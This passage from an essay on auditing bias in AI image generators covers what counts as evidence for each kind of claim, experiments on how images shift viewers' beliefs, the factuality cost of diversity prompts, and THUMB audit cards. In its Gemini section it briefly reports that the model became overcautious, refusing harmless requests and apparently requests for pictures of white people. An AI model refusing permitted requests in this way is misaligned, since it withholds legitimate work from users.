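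How much sample size matters depends on the claim. One Swiss German is enough to establish that lederhosen are Bavarian, because other people can check that. Establishing what most people in Kerala would like to see would take a survey, because four people are too few.

Participants also have only as much influence as researchers and companies give them. Johnson and colleagues consulted participants in a single workshop and decided themselves which criteria to include. Some participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops worried that companies would extract cultural knowledge from communities, which would then lose control of it. One suggested that a generator should refuse to depict a community that doesn't want developers to use its data.

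Pride or politics can influence which pictures people prefer. Braille notetakers come with either a standard keyboard or a braille one, but the blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard. Those pictures emphasise touch and fit the participants' campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. The preference doesn't affect the scores, because the rubric accepts both keyboards, but it isn't a mistake either. A charity could reasonably follow it when choosing a picture for its posters, while an encyclopedia should show both kinds.

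Johnson and colleagues asked the Indian participants to imagine that a company wanted the pictures for a tourism advertisement, which may have encouraged them to favour traditional details, such as shirtless oarsmen in matching white cloths. A rubric may therefore suit one purpose and not another. The researchers could repeat the Kerala workshop with pictures for a news report and see whether the criteria change. They could also mark which criteria describe the object and which express a preference, so that people who need only an accurate picture can ignore the preferences.

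## What counts as a finding when methods are combined

When researchers combine counting with interpretation, one sentence can contain several claims. "The generator reproduces sexist ideas about doctors" implies that its pictures of male and female doctors differ, that viewers would see the difference as sexist, and that it comes from ideas people already hold. Counting stethoscopes in the pictures could show that they differ, but not how viewers see them or where the difference came from.

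### Five kinds of claim

A study can make any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs differ between groups | A count with stated prompts, sample size and margin of error | No gap, or a gap that appears with only one wording or one labelling program |
| The difference means something to viewers | Reactions from viewers who don't know what the researchers expect | Viewers don't notice it, or take it to mean something else |
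| It has a particular cause | Changing the suspected cause, and nothing else, changes the outputs | The outputs stay the same after the change |
| It helps to sustain a social structure | People who see these pictures do more to preserve an inequality than people who see others | Large, long studies find no effect, or a negligible one |
| Someone is responsible for it | Records of what they knew and could have done, and an argument that they had a duty to act | They could not have foreseen it, or every alternative would have been worse |

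The claim that outputs differ is usually the easiest to support, but none of the other claims follows from it. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) reports that the pictures leaned strongly towards one gender in nearly 90% of 300 cases (100 prompts on each of three generators).

A study can also be wrong about one claim and right about another. Researchers who blame the training data for an insulting label that came from a filter are wrong about the cause but right that the label is insulting. A company that knew about the label and could easily have removed it is responsible for it, even if nobody who saw it changed their beliefs.

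The claims also differ in how easily evidence can refute them. Equal counts in 1,000 pictures are good evidence that the outputs don't differ much. But if 50 people look at pictures for ten minutes and their beliefs stay the same, that is hardly any evidence about the effect of seeing such pictures for years.

### Women at work as decoration

One example is the claim that generated images show women at work as decoration, there to be looked at while the men do the job.

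Existing counts offer some support for the idea that images present women as decoration. Some audits have found more women than men smiling, and *The Digital Mirror* reports that women in Ideogram's pictures were also more likely to show their teeth. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. But a surgeon can be young and smile while operating, so neither smiling nor apparent age measures decoration.

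A more direct study would count how many people are shown doing a task from their job. Researchers could generate 500 pictures of women and 500 of men in the same 20 jobs, changing only the gender in the prompt. They could then hide the heads so that labellers judge the pose and hands without seeing a face. If 60% of the men and 35% of the women were shown working, the margin of error for this 25-point gap would be about 6 points, so chance couldn't explain it. The claim would fail if women were shown working as often as men, or if the gap disappeared when the prompt asked for a "photo" instead of a "portrait".

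Finding out whether the poses mean anything would require asking viewers. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) inferred who someone was from combinations of details, such as a lab coat, glasses, a laptop and a look of concentration. They also saw stereotypes in objects and settings. Such details clearly matter to viewers, but these responses don't show how viewers would interpret a woman who is posing.

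To find out, researchers could ask viewers what each person in a picture is doing there and whom they would ask for help with the work. The pictures should include men who pose and women who work. If viewers took posing women for models and posing men for managers, a count of poses would understate the difference in how the pictures portray women and men. If they took the posing women for managers too, the claim about decoration would fail.

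The gap could have several causes. Photographers may pose women more often in stock photographs, or a filter that favours attractive portraits may have removed pictures of women working. To test the first explanation, researchers could train one small generator with the stock photographs removed and another with an equal number of randomly chosen pictures removed. If the gap fell from 25 points to 8 without the stock photographs, but only to 24 without the random pictures, the stock photographs would be the main cause in that generator. If it stayed near 25 in both, the researchers would have to test other explanations.

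The claim that such pictures help to sustain women's lower position at work implies that this position would improve, at least slightly, if people saw different ones. A careers service could randomly send some schools leaflets that show women posing and others leaflets that show women working, then compare which courses the girls apply for a year later. The comparison should also account for what publishers would do without a generator. If the careers service would otherwise have bought a stock photograph of a woman in the same pose, the generator makes no difference to its readers.

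Even if the leaflets had an effect, the developer would not necessarily be responsible. As with Google's labels, responsibility depends on what the company's staff knew and could have changed, and on whether they had a duty to act. Company documents and interviews could show what staff knew and could have changed, but establishing a duty requires a moral argument. The careers service may share the responsibility because it chose the picture.

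### Do images change what viewers believe?

The claim about social structure depends on whether pictures change what people believe or do. Much of the evidence comes from search results. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb with text from the same platforms. Google's images of 685 occupations were on average about 57.5% male, while the occupations were about 54% male in American labour statistics.

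They also ran an experiment in which 423 American adults searched Google. People in one group each searched for pictures of 22 occupations, people in another searched for text about them in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (women) to 1 (men). Ratings were 0.06 further from zero in the picture group than in either of the other groups. The text group did not differ measurably from the control group. Ratings for the occupation "model" averaged −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

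This is strong evidence that searching for pictures caused the difference, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and had found similar results in an earlier study. But the effect was small. The pictures participants found were more gendered than the text by 0.42 on the same scale, while the groups' ratings differed by only a seventh of that. Participants also rated each occupation just after finding a picture of it, so some may have been describing the picture rather than a lasting belief.

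Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when "men" and science share one response key and "women" and the arts share another than when the pairs are reversed. The picture group showed more bias than the control group, but not significantly more than the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still differed significantly from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

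*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) studied generated images directly, in three experiments with 1,881 Americans in total. Most participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They saw four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and the researchers controlled how many showed women. An implicit association test then measured how strongly participants linked brilliance with men. The table gives the average scores, where 0 means no bias.

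| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | | 0.18 | |
| Four of four people fitting the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three of four fitting it | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four of four contradicting the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase the bias, although the first study could rule out only an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations from pictures that all fitted the stereotype. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced the bias in the first study. In the second, the reduction was significant only compared with people who saw no pictures, and in the third it disappeared. Averaged over the three studies, people who saw these pictures scored about 0.04 lower than those who saw only objects, with a margin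 of error of about 0.04, so the effect could be small or absent. The researchers suggest that political news in early 2025 may have weakened it in the third study, but they did not test this.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Guilbeault and colleagues had participants rate occupations they had just looked up, while Sim and colleagues measured beliefs about brilliance, which the pictures suggested only indirectly. In another experiment on occupations, described by Website Planet, participants saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they were more likely to associate the role with white men. Pictures can therefore affect whom people imagine in a job, at least for a short time, but it is much less clear that they change broader beliefs about men and women.

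Evidence about social structure also has to connect beliefs to decisions and existing inequalities. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tried to do this in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They searched Google Images for the local word for "person" in 37 countries, counted the men and women among the first 100 results, and compared the counts with a measure of each country's gender inequality. This comparison can show whether pictures reflect inequality, but not whether they add to it. According to Sim and colleagues, the paper also found that people who had seen more stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. A study of the whole cycle, from inequality to search results to hiring and back, would follow real employers over time.

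These experiments mainly varied or compared how often men and women appeared. None of them tested poses, so they provide little evidence about decoration. The hiring exercise by Alvero and colleagues comes closer because it concerned attractiveness, but its participants looked at faces rather than people working.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Two methods can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same pictures. In early February 2024, Google's chatbot, Gemini, began generating pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

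The next day the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had meant it to refuse pictures of any group.

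Raghavan was in a good position to know the causes, but he published no test results that outsiders could check and didn't say how the tuning worked. Smith and colleagues describe one common technique, which adds words such as "female" or "Latino" to prompts that name only a job. They consider it superficial because it leaves the model's own associations unchanged.

A diversity count and a check of historical accuracy can disagree. Suppose an audit uses seven racial categories, and a generator draws the American Founding Fathers as a group of White, Black and East Asian men. The picture scores higher on diversity than an all-White picture because it contains three groups instead of one. But the real Founding Fathers were all White. The picture correctly includes White men and leaves out four other groups, while wrongly including Black and East Asian men, so its historical accuracy is 5/7,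 or 71%, compared with 100% for the all-White picture.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, applied this measure to pictures of people in historical events, with 600 test cases for race. They compared plain prompts with prompts that asked for diversity, and also tried adding historical facts from Wikipedia. The table shows their results for DALL-E 3. The last column converts their diversity score into the average number of racial groups shown beyond those really involved.

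| Prompt | Historical accuracy | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for "diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with historical facts added | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Says that anyone can have the role, whatever their skin colour | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with historical facts added | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Asking for diversity made the pictures less accurate, but even the plain prompts produced more than one extra group on average. Some of these extra groups may be errors by the software that labelled the faces. If it mistook one white face in a crowd for a Middle Eastern one, it would add a group. The same software labelled the pictures from every prompt, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the figure for any one prompt.

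Accuracy doesn't capture everything that is wrong with such pictures either. A picture of White, Black and East Asian Vikings would also score 5/7, and so would a picture of Nazi soldiers from the same three groups. But the picture of the soldiers is worse, because it makes people the Nazis persecuted look like their persecutors. Recognizing this requires knowing what the Nazis did, and the score doesn't reflect it because the formula gives every wrong group the same weight.

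The diversity count and the historical objection can both be correct, because the count measures who appears in the pictures, while the objection is about what the pictures imply about the past. The mistake was to apply one standard to every prompt. Kiden and colleagues cite the images of Nazi soldiers as an example of how correcting a bias without considering context can cause other harms.

Raghavan distinguishes open requests from requests with a historical setting, which resolves the clearest cases. A request for "a surgeon in London in 1950" is harder. Some surgeons then were women, so a single picture of a woman surgeon could be accurate, but a set in which half the surgeons were women would not be.

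Even for present-day jobs, people disagree about which standard generated pictures should meet. In the third study by Sim and colleagues, 44% of participants wanted the pictures to match the real shares of women and men in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, and only 4% wanted pictures that went against the stereotype. Women were more likely to prefer equal numbers after seeing balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures, whereas men's preferences hardly changed. Developers can use a survey like this to learn who is likely to object to a standard, but not to determine which standard is fair.

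### What simple numbers can change

Context makes an audit more informative but its result harder to state briefly. One argument for simple numbers is that companies sometimes act on them. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied what happened after Buolamwini and Gebru audited face-analysis software. The three companies named in the audit, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

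They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This contrast suggests that public naming made a difference. But the first audit had not tested these two companies, so we can't tell from it whether their software had also been improving. The named companies were not a random sample either. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) still described the real-world impact of audits as hard to understand.

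Image generators have not shown such a clear response. The newest version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested was as far from an even split as the oldest, although researchers had repeatedly published figures about earlier versions. A likely reason for the difference is that face-analysis software has a correct answer for each photograph. A company whose gender-recognition software misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women has failed by its own standard. No such standard sets how many generated doctors should be women, so a developer can dispute the target.

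Simple numbers are also easy to understand. Ding and colleagues showed people a generator's biases either in tables or as portraits. Participants understood the two formats about equally well, and with either one they became less confident that AI treats different groups of people equally. An auditor may therefore not need striking pictures to explain a disparity to the public.

### THUMB cards

The argument for considering context is that the same disparity can matter greatly in one use and hardly at all in another. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose THUMB cards, short forms for planning and recording an audit of gender bias. On each card, the auditor describes how people will use the pictures, how bias might appear, which harms might result and which tests could detect them. Luna and colleagues treat the harms as hypotheses and don't infer them from a disparity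 alone.

They provide three examples, based on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

| Use | Risk level | Example of possible bias | Suggested audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police sketches of suspects | High | The suspect looks male although the witness didn't mention gender | Gender counts, association scores and tests of practical performance, repeated with different wordings |
| Health campaigns and media | Limited | A request for a female doctor produces a nurse | Gender counts first, then association scores and checks that pictures follow the prompt |
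| Classroom and creative pictures | Minimal | "A nurse" usually produces a woman | A light check of gender counts, with more tests if needed |

The police example shows why it matters how a generator is used. A generator that drew half of all robbers as women would satisfy demographic parity, but it could still give the police the wrong picture of a particular robber. The most important test for this use is whether each sketch matches what the witness described.

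The available tests limit how useful the cards are. Luna and colleagues list 38 methods from recent research, and 28 of them begin by predicting the gender of the person in the picture. Only one, from Sim and colleagues, measures how pictures affect viewers' biases. An auditor can therefore write a hypothesis about harm to viewers but has few established ways to test it.

The card for health campaigns comes close to the claim about decoration when it mentions that generated female doctors wore make-up and appeared at more flattering camera angles. But it mainly suggests detecting degrading portrayals with software that flags sexual images, and that software would probably miss a fully clothed doctor posing for the camera. Counting who is shown doing a medical task would be a better test.

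The risk levels also come from the law rather than from evidence about pictures. Classroom illustrations count as minimal risk, although children may see them for years. The three cards set targets but don't specify how large a gap is acceptable. Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the whole procedure.

A card might have helped with Gemini. Luna and colleagues include the historical accuracy measure from Wan and colleagues among their tests for educational pictures, so a card for history lessons could have required both a gender count and an accuracy check. But someone would first have had to anticipate history lessons as a use, and people could use Gemini for almost anything.

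### A reporting standard

Combined studies would be easier to judge if researchers followed four rules.

- **State the theory before collecting the data.** Researchers should also say which result would count against it. If a close reading produced the idea, they can call it exploratory and test it on new pictures.
- **Name rival explanations.** For the claim about decoration, these include posed stock photographs and the wording of the prompt. The report should say which of them the study can rule out.
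- **Report results that don't fit.** This includes failed predictions, exceptions in close readings, and the number of pictures the researchers generated but did not discuss.
- **Separate what was measured from what was interpreted.** "The women were working in 35% of the pictures and the men in 60%" is a measurement. "The pictures present women as decoration" is an interpretation, and readers should be able to reject it and still use the figures.

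A study doesn't have to establish all five kinds of claim. A careful count is useful without a theory of who is responsible, as long as the title and abstract don't suggest that the study has one. Sim and colleagues followed the third rule when they reported that their main effect did not replicate. But their title, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, could lead readers to think that stereotyped pictures made people more biased, which the experiments did not show. They could have been more exact by saying in the title that pictures contradicting a stereotype reduced implicit bias in some experiments.
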